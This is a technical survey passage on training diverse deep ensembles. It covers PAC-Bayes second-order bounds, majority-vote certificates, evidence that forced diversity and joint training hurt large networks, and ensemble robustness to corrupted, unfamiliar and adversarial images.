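$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat L(w_m)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\big(p_m(y_i\mid x_i)-\bar p(y_i\mid x_i)\big)^2}{2\,p_{\max}(y_i\mid x_i)^2}\;-\;\frac{1}{nM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\pi(w_m)$$

The first term is the loss used to train members independently, and the last is weight decay if the prior is Gaussian. Only the middle term is new. It needs no discriminator or kernel, but the members have to train together on the same batches so that the algorithm can compute their mean prediction.

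In the example with classes A and B, the second-order bound is lowest when model 1 has 78% of the weight. The mixture's NLL is then 0.756, much better than the 1.094 of model 1 alone but worse than the achievable 0.688.

### How loose the variance term is

The variance term is least accurate where averaging helps most. Suppose one member gives the true class 0.5 and the other is confidently wrong, at 0.01. The Jensen gap is then 1.283, but the variance term accounts for less than a tenth of it. Masegosa also proposed a tighter term, which replaces 1/(2p_max²) with a factor that depends on the members' mean as well:

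| | Members at 0.9 and 0.5 | Members at 0.5 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True Jensen gap | 0.043 | 1.283 |
| Tighter variance term | 0.034 | 0.287 |
| Variance term | 0.025 | 0.120 |
| Variance term with p_max = 1 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The last row matters because Masegosa's code sets p_max to 1 for classification, assuming that some network could classify any example perfectly. The tighter term performed better in experiments, but the proof for pairs of networks doesn't cover it, so it has no PAC-Bayes guarantee.

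With p_max at 1, the objective is much gentler than repulsion between outputs, which in function-space WGD can be many times stronger than the push towards the correct label. The NLL pushes a member's probability for the true class up with strength 1/p, and the variance term adds the member's probability minus the ensemble mean. For the member at 0.5, the push falls from 2.0 to 1.8. For the member at 0.9, it rises from 1.11 to 1.31. The total is always positive, so the objective pushes every member towards the correct label on every training example.

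The variance term thus mainly shifts each member's training towards the examples it already predicts better than the other members. This could let small networks that can't fit the whole training set specialise.

For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies that the variance term equals the Jensen gap exactly, so the average loss minus the variance is the ensemble's own training loss. Ortega and colleagues note that the objective is then the same as negative correlation learning, a method from 1999. The same holds approximately for NLL. The more closely the variance term matches the Jensen gap, the more the method resembles training the averaged prediction as if it came from one large network.

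### Complexity, and training data the members already fit

For a real network, the complexity term makes the bound too loose to be a useful guarantee. A Gaussian prior gives any single weight vector a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Masegosa avoids this by counting only the weight vectors that a computer can store. With a uniform prior over these vectors, a network with a million 32-bit weights has a KL divergence of about 22 million. Divided by 50,000 training images, this adds 444 to the bound on the NLL, while uniform guessing on a ten-class problem gives an NLL of 2.3.

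A large constant in the bound does no harm during training, because it doesn't change which weights minimise the objective. But the bound can't be used to predict how well the trained ensemble will perform, and the argument for minimising it weakens when the penalty is hundreds of times larger than the quantities being traded off.

The variance term also shrinks as the members fit the training data. If two members give the true class of a training image probabilities of 0.999 and 0.995, the variance term is 0.000002 with p_max at 1. Ortega and colleagues proved that the variance term cannot exceed the members' average loss, so when that loss is nearly zero on the training data, the variance term is too. They conclude that minimising the bound directly becomes useless for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

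Such networks can still disagree on new inputs. Ortega and colleagues distinguish variance on the training set from variance on new data. Variance on new data is the kind that reduces the ensemble's loss, and independent training already produces it.

### Lowering the limit and lowering the loss

An ensemble with a lower upper bound on its loss can still have a higher true loss. For example, one ensemble might have a bound of 0.40 and a true loss of 0.30, while another has a bound of 0.38 and a true loss of 0.33. Justifying the bound as a training objective therefore requires a further argument or an experiment.

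Masegosa gives a partial argument for minimising the second-order bound. If the data distribution were known exactly, the mixture that minimises this bound would predict at least as well as the one that minimises the average loss. That second mixture amounts to the single best model, so the result does not show an advantage over a deep ensemble. Masegosa also leaves open when the improvement is strict, though there is none if one model in the class matches the data distribution exactly.

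Masegosa's experiment fitting small networks to a noisy sine wave shows how much this condition matters. When the data were far noisier than the networks assumed, a single network had an NLL of 50.4 and the second-order ensemble 39.0, or 15.9 with the tighter variance term. No single network could represent the noise, but the spread among the networks widened the averaged prediction. When the assumed noise was correct, the single network had an NLL of 1.41, while the two ensembles had 2.51 and 2.56. In theory the ensembles should have matched the single network, but their members still spread out.

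### From the variance of losses to particle methods

The repulsive term in WGD has a Bayesian justification that requires infinitely many members. In *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality*, Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2021) looked for a justification that also holds for five or ten members. They replaced the variance of the members' probabilities with the variance of their losses, weighted so that the result is still a lower bound on the Jensen gap. For the members at 0.9 and 0.5, this weighted variance is 0.013, about half of Masegosa's variance term.

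The weaker limit is easier to connect with kernels. The variance of the losses depends on the squared differences between pairs of members, and one can put these into a Gaussian kernel:

$$G_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln p_i-\ln p_j)^2}{8h^2}\right),\qquad \ell(\bar p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\ell(p_i)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_jG_{ij}\Big)$$

Here p_i is member i's probability for the true class, and h is a scale that depends on all the members' probabilities. Like a kernel density estimate, the average inside the logarithm measures how closely the members' losses cluster around member i's. This average is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and the limit falls as these losses spread out.

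If one treats h as a constant, gradient descent on the right-hand side updates each member with its own gradient plus a repulsive term. The repulsion has the same form as in w-SGLD, a particle method whose update contains the WGD repulsion and a second, similar fraction. From the same inequality, Futami and colleagues derived another particle method and determinantal point processes, which favor sets of models whose kernel matrix has a large determinant. They could not derive SVGD, because SVGD averages the members' gradients.

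This gives a reason to use repulsion in a small ensemble, since the repulsive term is part of an upper bound on the ensemble's loss. But the kernel in the inequality compares losses, while the methods in use compare weights, outputs or features. Two networks with distant weights can have the same loss on every example, and the distance between them then does not lower the bound. For regression, Futami and colleagues showed that repelling losses amounts to repelling outputs plus a correction. The bound is also loose. In the example, the kernel version accounts for 0.009 of the true gap of 0.043.

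### Experiments

Masegosa's main experiments used very small networks, with one hidden layer of 20 units. The members started from the same weights and saw the same batches, so that any gain would come from the variance term. Strictly speaking, exact copies receive identical gradients even with the variance term, so something else, perhaps rounding, must have separated them first. The table gives the NLL on 10,000 test images:

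| | One network | Three, variance term | Three, tighter variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.424 | 0.407 | 0.348 |
| CIFAR-10, in greyscale | 1.835 | 1.807 | 1.759 |

The tighter term lowered the NLL by 18% on FashionMNIST and by 4% on CIFAR-10. The networks were weak, judged against the NLL of 2.303 that uniform guessing gives on CIFAR-10. Masegosa did not compare them with three independently trained networks, which would also have beaten a single network.

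Ortega and colleagues added that comparison, using ensembles of four networks and five random seeds. The second-order objective gave more diversity and a lower test loss than independent training with a 50-unit network that predicts wine quality, and with LeNet5, a small early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNet-20, which fits the CIFAR training sets almost completely, the objective added little diversity, and the test loss was similar or worse. This matches their analysis of the fading variance term. LeNet5 ensembles also got worse as they gained members, which they could not explain.

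Futami and colleagues tested both Masegosa's objective and their own, which rewards the variance of the losses:

| | Independent training | Variance of probabilities | Variance of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, NLL | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.5% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.215 | 0.270 | 0.238 |

The MNIST (handwritten digit) ensembles had ten networks with two hidden layers of 400 units, and the CIFAR-10 ensembles had six ResNet-32 networks. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with Masegosa's objective than with independent training, a larger increase than one would expect if the diversity term merely faded. Later work with large networks has examined this harm more closely.

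On six small regression datasets, with ensembles of 20 one-hidden-layer networks, Masegosa's objective had a higher error than independent training on four and a lower error on two. Rewarding the variance of losses instead gave a lower error than independent training on all six. Futami and colleagues suggest that rewarding the variance of probabilities spreads the members too widely for each to fit the data.

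Wide spread can help a system decide what to try next. Futami and colleagues also tested ensembles on four bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, sees only that action's reward, and uses the ensemble's uncertainty to decide when to explore. On a task based on classifying forest cover, the algorithm's total loss relative to random choice was 0.61 with independent training, 0.40 with Masegosa's objective and 0.29 with the variance-of-losses objective. Both second-order objectives beat independent training on all four problems.

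### Bounds one can compute for a majority vote

Some PAC-Bayes bounds give usable numbers, but they apply to majority votes rather than averaged probabilities. In a weighted majority vote, each member votes for one class and the class with the most weight wins. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because this loss has a maximum, every term in the bound can be computed.

The simplest such bound limits the vote's error to twice the members' average error, because members with at least half the weight must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. Like the ordinary bound, it does not depend on the members' diversity. A second-order version limits the vote's error to four times the joint error, the probability that two members drawn at random are both wrong. For example, if five equally weighted members are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the joint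 error is 2.8%, because the two draws pick the same member one time in five. The limit is then 11.2%, compared with 20% from the simpler bound. If all five make the same mistakes, the joint error is 10% and the limit rises to 40%.

*A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) tightens the simpler bound by considering how the weights can split. With five equal members, a wrong vote needs at least three wrong members, which together hold 60% of the weight. The vote's error is therefore at most the average error divided by 0.6, or 16.7% in the example. The limit gets tighter as the weights become more uneven, and is tightest when one member has all the weight and the model is no longer an ensemble.

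The experiments show this conflict. Leblanc and Germain compared the bounds on 12 datasets. For MNIST, the voters were 200 decision trees:

| Bound | Certified error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the average error | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| Four times the joint error | 44.7% | 4.4% |
| Weight-splitting bound, applied to single trees | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Weight-splitting bound, applied to randomly weighted votes | 31.3% | 4.3% |

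The vote with the tightest certificate had about five times the error of the best votes. The last row is a better compromise. Its bound starts from the average error of many randomly weighted votes, which already benefit from averaging, instead of the average error of single trees.

Bastian and colleagues also work with randomly weighted votes. An earlier method certified a procedure that draws new weights for every prediction, so the same input could get different answers each time. Bastian and colleagues instead draw one set of weights from the learned distribution and keep it. Their bound holds with high probability over both the training sample and this single draw. They report much tighter certificates than the classical majority-vote bounds give, and accuracy competitive with the method that redraws its weights.

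Unlike the second-order training objective, these results give a bound, at a stated confidence level, that applies to the classifier in use. They bound only the error rate of a vote, not NLL or calibration error. The voters must also be independent of the data used to score them. Leblanc and Germain grew half of their trees on each half of the training data and scored them on the other half. A deep ensemble would lose accuracy if each network trained on half the data.

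For many users, a held-out test set is a simpler way to get a guarantee. If a model misclassifies 4.4% of 10,000 held-out images, its true error is below 4.8% with 95% confidence. This holds for any training method, provided that nobody used those images to make choices about the model or its training.

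## When forced disagreement makes an ensemble worse

Masegosa's variance term lowered the test loss of small networks but raised the error of ResNet-32 ensembles on CIFAR-10. Abe and colleagues tested other networks and other diversity terms and found the same pattern. Objectives that push members' predictions apart usually improve ensembles of small networks and worsen ensembles of large ones.

### Encouraging and discouraging diversity

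Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, with four members each (three on ImageNet). The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet. The large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet, all standard image classifiers with millions of weights. Each ensemble minimised its members' average loss minus a weighted diversity term. With a negative weight, the same term penalised disagreement instead of rewarding it. They tried four terms:

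- the variance of the probabilities that the members give the true class, a version of the term in second-order PAC-Bayes bounds
- the Jensen gap
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the members' full predictions, which measures how far a set of probability distributions spreads around its average
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member and the average of the others

They counted an ensemble as better or worse than independent training only if its accuracy lay more than two standard errors from the baseline:

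| | Hurt | No significant change | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity encouraged (86 ensembles) | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Large networks, diversity encouraged (134) | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Small networks, diversity discouraged (82) | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Large networks, diversity discouraged (155) | 26% | 50% | 24% |

The effect of the PAC-Bayes variance term differed most between small and large networks. It helped all 20 ensembles of small networks and hurt 25 of the 35 ensembles of large ones. The one-against-the-others divergence was the least effective of the four for small networks, hurting 11 ensembles and helping 10. NLL, Brier score and calibration error followed the same pattern as accuracy.

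The 10% of large ensembles that improved may have done so by chance. The band extends two standard errors from the baseline mean, which with four runs equals one standard deviation between runs, so an ensemble with no real change would land above it about one time in six. Chance can't explain why 61% fell below it. However, the percentages cover every strength that Abe and colleagues tried, including strong ones that nobody would keep after tuning. They also used one training recipe per dataset for all the large networks. A practitioner who tuned the strength and the learning rate together would probably see less harm than the table shows.

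The ImageNet test used three ResNet-18 networks and the Jensen gap. Since the members' average loss minus the gap is the ensemble's own loss, subtracting λ times the gap gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ell(p_m)+\lambda\,\ell(\bar p)$$

Setting λ to 0 trains the members independently, and setting it to 1 trains the averaged prediction as if the ensemble were one network. Accuracy was 71.49% with independent training, 71.10% with λ at 0.5 and 70.16% with λ at 0.9. Each figure comes from one ensemble, so the drop at 0.5 could be noise. At 0.9, the ensemble made about 660 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images than with independent training.

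### Confident members have no room to differ

Suppose two members both give the right class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's NLL is 0.010. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so even if one member rises to 1, the other can fall only to 0.98 without lowering the average. The Jensen gap is then 0.00005. To get a gap of about 0.06 while one member stays at 0.99, the other has to fall to 0.5, which raises the ensemble's NLL to 0.294, about 29 times its original value.

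The members have much more room to disagree on an image when both give the true class a low probability. If both give it 0.3, the ensemble's NLL is 1.204. If one member rises to 0.6 and the other falls to 0.1, the gap is 0.357 and the ensemble's NLL improves to 1.050.

A good diversity term would therefore act only on images that the ensemble is going to get wrong. Abe and colleagues found that a standard ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which their diversity training had produced the most disagreement. This was true of small and large networks, and of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. But large networks make many more confident, correct predictions that diversity training can spoil. In an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, about 55% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

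With λ below 1, the damage comes from weaker correction of a member's errors, not from any reward for losing confidence on a training image. Suppose one member gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. Independent training pushes the second member's probability up with a strength of 1/0.01 = 100. With λ at 0.9, the strength is only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (1/0.5) = 11.8, because the ensemble's loss is already low. The second member therefore stays weak for longer, and some of that weakness reappears on test images.

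Training can instead target mistakes directly by giving more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong, as boosting does. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* notes that this fails when the earlier members make no training mistakes, or so few that the next member fits accidental patterns in those mistakes. It describes the general problem of rewarding diversity in individual members as still open.

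Regression does not have this ceiling because its outputs have no upper limit. If the answer is 10, members can predict 9 and 11 and still average to 10. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large image classifiers on squared error instead of NLL, and 12 of the 16 ensembles trained to encourage diversity beat the baseline. These models were still classifiers, with class labels as numerical targets, so the result is better evidence about the loss than about regression.

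Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain targets, should help for a similar reason. With ten classes and the usual smoothing of 0.1, the target for the right class is 0.91, so a member's predicted probability can move above or below it. In the experiment, label smoothing reduced the harm, but stronger diversity terms still gave worse ensembles.

### Network size and the value of better members

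On this account, small networks benefit because they are often unsure or wrong. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern outside image recognition. On tabular data about forest cover, they trained plain networks ranging from two layers of 32 units to eight layers of 1,024. Encouraging diversity helped the smallest networks and hurt the largest at every strength. The second largest improved at a moderate strength, then got worse as the strength increased.

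They also trained ResNet-18 ensembles with no diversity term, varying the width from 1/16 to 4 times the usual number of channels. Wider members always made a better ensemble. At small widths, part of the improvement came from increasing diversity, but beyond a certain width diversity fell and all of the improvement came from better individual members.

Abe and colleagues don't settle whether network size matters in itself or only because large networks are confident. The label-smoothing result suggests that confidence isn't the only reason, although a smoothing of 0.1 may have been too mild to tell. They guess that discouraging diversity is so often harmless in large networks because it reduces the variation between training runs, much as a bigger network would, but they haven't confirmed this.

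Mixing architectures can make an ensemble diverse without a diversity term in training and without weakening its members. Abe and colleagues built nearly 1,500 ensembles of four networks with different architectures but similar performance, drawn from 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. For a given average member loss, these mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. But the best ensembles contained the strongest members, which made nearly identical predictions. When choosing from a pool of trained networks, picking the best ones helps more than picking the most varied.

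### Learner collusion

If the ensemble's loss is what matters, the natural objective is λ = 1, called joint training. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) compared it with independent training for eight architectures on ImageNet in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. Joint training was less accurate for all eight, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. The independent ensembles were not especially well trained, since Abe and colleagues got 71.5% from only three ResNet-18s, but the training recipe alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

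Jeffares and colleagues blame offsets that cancel in the average, which they call learner collusion. The word is a metaphor: the members plan nothing, and gradient descent on the joint loss simply does not remove the offsets. Take two members that predict a number whose true value is 10, with squared error as the loss:

| Predictions | Average loss of members | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
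| Training input, no offsets: 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training input, offsets of +3 and −3: 13 and 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| New input, offsets of +3.5 and −2: 13.5 and 8 | 8.13 | 7.56 | 0.56 |
| New input, independent training: 10.5 and 9.7 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

On the training input, the pair with offsets looks far more diverse than the pair without, and its joint loss is still zero. Independent training would give that pair a loss of 9 and pull both predictions back to 10. Partial joint training gives it a loss of 9(1 − λ), which is 4.5 at λ = 0.5 but only 0.9 at λ = 0.9. Above λ = 1 the loss becomes negative, and larger offsets lower it without limit. Jeffares and colleagues proved that this happens for a wide range of loss functions.

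Offsets that vary with the input can do harm because training makes them cancel only on the examples it has seen, whereas constant offsets would also cancel on new data. In the third row, the varying offsets miss cancelling by 0.75. Even if the offsets cancel perfectly, two members that amount to one prediction plus offsets share all their real errors, so averaging removes none of those errors.

For squared error, λ also determines the size of the distortion exactly. Partial joint training is equivalent to training each member separately on a target shifted by α times the ensemble's current error, where λ = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². If the true value is 10 and the ensemble predicts 9, the members' target is 11 at λ = 0.75 and 19 at λ = 0.99. So the trouble should appear suddenly as λ approaches 1.

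It did so in experiments on four small tabular regression datasets. Diversity on test data stayed low for most values of λ and then rose sharply near λ = 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Jeffares and colleagues then subtracted each member's constant offset, which changes no ensemble prediction. At λ = 1 this removed about half of the diversity. They also deleted 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training. Test error increased a lot for the jointly trained ensembles and only slightly at lower λ, as expected if the jointly trained members were cancelling one another's errors.

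On one of the four datasets, which covers Facebook posts, diversity also rose sharply but the test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues think that a single input feature held nearly all the useful information, so losing real diversity did no harm because it could not have improved the predictions.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training was again the worst setting, with a larger gap between training and test loss. Intermediate values did better, and for a simple convolutional network they gave the lowest test loss. Leaving out random members in each training batch did not fix the problem with joint training. It made the offsets harder to coordinate and reduced the inflated diversity, but each member saw less data and became weaker, as with bagging.

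### Is collusion the right explanation?

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) dispute the account in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. They point out that extra diversity always comes with a higher average loss for the members. In the second row of the table, the offsets add 9 to both the diversity and the members' average loss, so they leave the joint loss unchanged. This is correct, and it weakens the idea that joint training rewards members for inflating their diversity. Joint training only stops penalising the offsets, so something else has to create them. They do appear in practice, however. In the image experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, diversity grew early in joint training, before the members' own errors began to fall.

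Özdogan and colleagues also report a case where a joint loss works well. They decode speech from magnetic recordings of the brain, combining many recordings of the same sound because single recordings are so noisy. Their method passes each recording through one network, averages the logits and computes a single loss. It did best in six of seven comparisons. In distinguishing 39 speech sounds from 100 recordings each, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 64.1%, against 56.5% for averaging the recordings first and 11.3% for training on single recordings and then averaging the probabilities. It did worse on a task with imagined digits, at 41.8% against 52.6%.

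This shows that training on an average can produce diversity that carries over to new data. It is weaker evidence about deep ensembles, because one set of weights processes every recording. Separate networks can add 3 to one member's output and subtract 3 from another's, but a single network can't, because it receives no information about which recording stands for which member.

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, that joint training fails because some members stop learning. Under a joint NLL, each member's gradient on an example is multiplied by its responsibility, which is its probability for the true answer divided by the sum of all the members' probabilities for that answer. If two members give the true answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their responsibilities are 0.989 and 0.011. The member that most needs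 correcting therefore receives about 1% of the training signal, compared with half under independent training.

Lin and colleagues tested this with ensembles of eight low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to one frozen language model. With Llama 3.2-3B, one of the eight adapters had a responsibility below 0.01 on 75% of 10,042 test questions, compared with 0.125 for an equal share. With Qwen3-4B, pure joint training ended with a higher joint loss than any setting that kept some individual loss, even on the training set. Collusion can't explain the higher training loss, because offsets that cancel don't change the loss on training data and instead hurt performance on new data.

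The remedy is to give the members' individual losses a weight of 0.1 (λ = 0.9 in the formula above), so that every adapter gets at least a little training signal from every example. Compared with pure joint training, which is a weak baseline, this lowered the joint loss on held-out questions for all four language models, and substantially for three. Starvation also eased as the language model became more capable, whereas the harm that Abe and colleagues measured grew with network size, so the two problems are probably distinct.

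Starvation doesn't explain everything that Jeffares and colleagues saw either. With squared error, the joint loss gives every member the same gradient at its output, so starvation can't occur, but the offsets still appeared in the regression experiments. Averaging logits also gives every member the same gradient, yet joint training on averaged logits failed on CIFAR too. Both mechanisms may well operate when the ensemble averages its members' probabilities.

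### Replications and exceptions from 2025 and 2026

*VICAL* (2026), the closest recent parallel to the study by Abe and colleagues, trains several expert classifiers on image datasets where a few classes have many examples and most have few. It adds a term that pushes each expert's prediction either away from the group's average or towards it. Pushing the experts apart made them more diverse but the ensemble worse, while pulling them together improved both the experts and the ensemble. *VICAL* suggests that forced diversity damages the features each expert learns, and uses a method based on consistency instead.

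Disagreement can come from the architecture rather than the loss. *NeuroTrails* (2025) splits one network into several heads that share their early layers. The heads disagree more when they share less of the network, and past a certain point the extra disagreement lowers performance.

*Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) uses the ensemble's prediction as part of its training signal and found no sign of collusion. The ensemble's error on one molecular property was 0.0190 when gradients passed through that prediction and 0.0191 when they did not, a difference well within the variation between three seeds. Linking members through their average doesn't by itself cause collusion, which fits the evidence that collusion appears only when the joint loss dominates.

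### What this means for DICE and feature repulsion

All four terms in the study by Abe and colleagues act on predictions. They say they did not address diversity in weights, features or gradients, so their results don't refute DICE or feature-space WGD. Fredsgaard and Schmidt still describe the value of explicit diversity objectives for large models as debated.

Ensemble members can use different features even where their predictions can't differ. For example, one may recognise a boat by its hull and another by the water. The ceiling doesn't limit this kind of diversity, but the diversity doesn't help on a photograph that both members confidently get right. More varied features can lower the ensemble's loss only on images where some member's prediction is uncertain, and an ordinary test set has few of those for a large network.

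The published results mostly fit this expectation. DICE improved accuracy with ResNet-32, which has about half a million weights, but showed no clear gain in the outside test with ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. Feature-space WGD improved accuracy with a medium-sized Wide ResNet but not with ResNet-50.

The trend is not clean, because the datasets and the tuning changed along with the networks, and feature-space WGD helped the narrowest Wide ResNet less than the wider ones. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier methods and found significant gains only with small networks or extra training data. They list DICE among the extra-data methods, but it trains on the ordinary training set, and its networks are small by the standard of those people now deploy. A direct test would run DICE and feature-space WGD on ResNet-18 at widths from a sixteenth to four times the usual, tuning the diversity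 strength separately at each width.

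## Robustness to corrupted, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Diversity objectives have little to improve on the ordinary test images that large networks already classify confidently and correctly, but more to offer on inputs that differ from the training data. Researchers call good performance on such inputs robustness, but the word covers four separate abilities, and each calls for members that differ in a different way:

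| Robustness to | What a test measures | How members should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | Accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy images | In their features, so that damage to one clue leaves others usable |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether confidence drops on images from none of the known classes | In their predictions on those images, because disagreement lowers the averaged confidence |
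| Adversarial inputs | Accuracy on images that someone has altered to cause mistakes | In their sensitivity to small pixel changes, so that one change doesn't mislead them all |
| Misleading cues | Accuracy when a cue that went with a class in training no longer does | In the cues they rely on, so that some member uses one that still works |

An ensemble can be robust to one of these kinds of input but not the others. For example, members that recognise boats by different parts may cope well with fog but all fail when someone alters the pixels to fool them.

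### Corrupted images

The standard tests, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 kinds of damage to the ordinary test images, at five strengths each. Yashima and colleagues expected feature-space WGD, which repels the members' features, to do well on them. The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted (C) images, with ten Wide ResNet-16-4 networks for CIFAR and five ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet:

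| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.4% | 73.7% | 77.4% | 46.7% | 75.7% | 37.7% |
| Independent training | 96.4% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 52.9% | 78.0% | 40.9% |
| Repulsion between outputs | 96.1% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 49.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Repulsion between features | 96.5% | 77.3% | 82.9% | 53.5% | 78.0% | 42.4% |

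The clearest sign of a benefit specific to corruption comes from ImageNet, where feature repulsion added 1.5 points on corrupted images and nothing on clean ones. Independent ensembling had already added 3.2 points over a single network, so repulsion increased that gain by almost half. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single ensemble, so the variation between training runs is unknown. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.6 points on both corrupted and clean images, so the ensemble there was better overall.

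Repulsion between outputs lowered accuracy as much on corrupted CIFAR-100 images as on clean ones. Repulsion between weights left accuracy on CIFAR-100-C unchanged at 52.8%. The heatmaps of influential image regions support the explanation in terms of features, since they overlapped less between ensemble members on corrupted images than on clean ones, and feature repulsion reduced the overlap further.

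### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on CIFAR-100 assigns one of its 100 classes to every image, even a photograph of something else. Ideally, its confidence in that class is low, so that a system can flag the image. Disagreement among an ensemble's members helps by lowering the averaged confidence. If two members each give 90% to the same class, the average is 90%, but if they give 90% to different classes, no class averages more than 50%.

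Researchers usually score the detection of unfamiliar inputs by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images get confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar image has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

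*DICE* reports this test for ensembles of four ResNet-32 branches trained on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, from two collections of scenes called LSUN and iSUN, and from CIFAR-10. The second column shows the effect of the information bottleneck without the penalty on shared features:

| Unfamiliar images | Independent | Bottleneck only | DICE | DICE, confidence scaled by discriminator |
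|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 72.4 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 69.1 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| LSUN, resized | 71.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| iSUN | 69.6 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |

DICE beat independent training on five of the six sets and lost on cropped LSUN. Much of the gain came from the bottleneck. When Ramé and Cord pooled the TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images, AUROC was 72.1 for independent training, 73.5 with the bottleneck alone and 73.8 with the full method, so the diversity term added 0.3 points.

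The last column uses the discriminator after training, when most adversarial methods would discard it. Ramé and Cord suspected that two members' features are more redundant on an unfamiliar image, because both may pick up the same irrelevant artefacts. The discriminator would then assign a higher probability to the two sets of features having come from one image, so they multiplied the ensemble's logits by 1 − w, where w is this probability averaged over all pairs of members. If the logits for two classes are 4 and 0, the confidence falls from 98% to 88% when w is 0.5, and to 69% when w is 0.8.

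This scaling raised AUROC on every set, and on all but CIFAR-10 it added more than the diversity term had. The discriminator's output alone was a poor detector, with a pooled AUROC of 70.9. Ordinary temperature scaling, which needs no discriminator, closed part of the gap. Pooled AUROC was then 73.6 for independent training, 74.7 for DICE and 76.9 for DICE with the discriminator. On cropped LSUN, temperature-scaled independent training matched the full combination (79.3 against 79.2).

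### Why attacks carry over between networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The usual method starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute this gradient. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the weights trains a similar network, alters images to mislead it, and hopes that the same images mislead the target.

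Transfer attacks often succeed because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile features, which help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change in the pixels. An attack on one network changes those features, so it also misleads the others. A small step that raises one network's loss as fast as possible raises another's in proportion to the cosine between their gradients. With a cosine of 0.8, the second network's loss rises 80% as fast as it would under an attack aimed at that network, and with a cosine of zero it doesn't rise.

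An ensemble of similar networks offers little protection, since an image that misleads one member probably misleads the rest. Diversity training is meant to prevent this, but how much it helps depends on the attack. If one member's loss depends only on pixel 1 and another's only on pixel 2, their gradients are orthogonal, and an attack on one member does not affect the other. But most tests limit the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker who knows both members can change both pixels by the full amount and raise each loss as much as if that member were the only target.

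### Diversity among the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a defence that diversifies only the probabilities members give to the wrong classes. An attack has to move the ensemble towards some wrong class, which should be harder if the members lean towards different ones.

For each training image, ADP rescales each member's probabilities for the wrong classes into a vector of length 1. It then rewards the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of dot products between these vectors. The determinant equals the squared volume the vectors span. For two members, it is one minus the squared cosine between their vectors, so it is 0 if they distribute probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they assign it to entirely different wrong classes.

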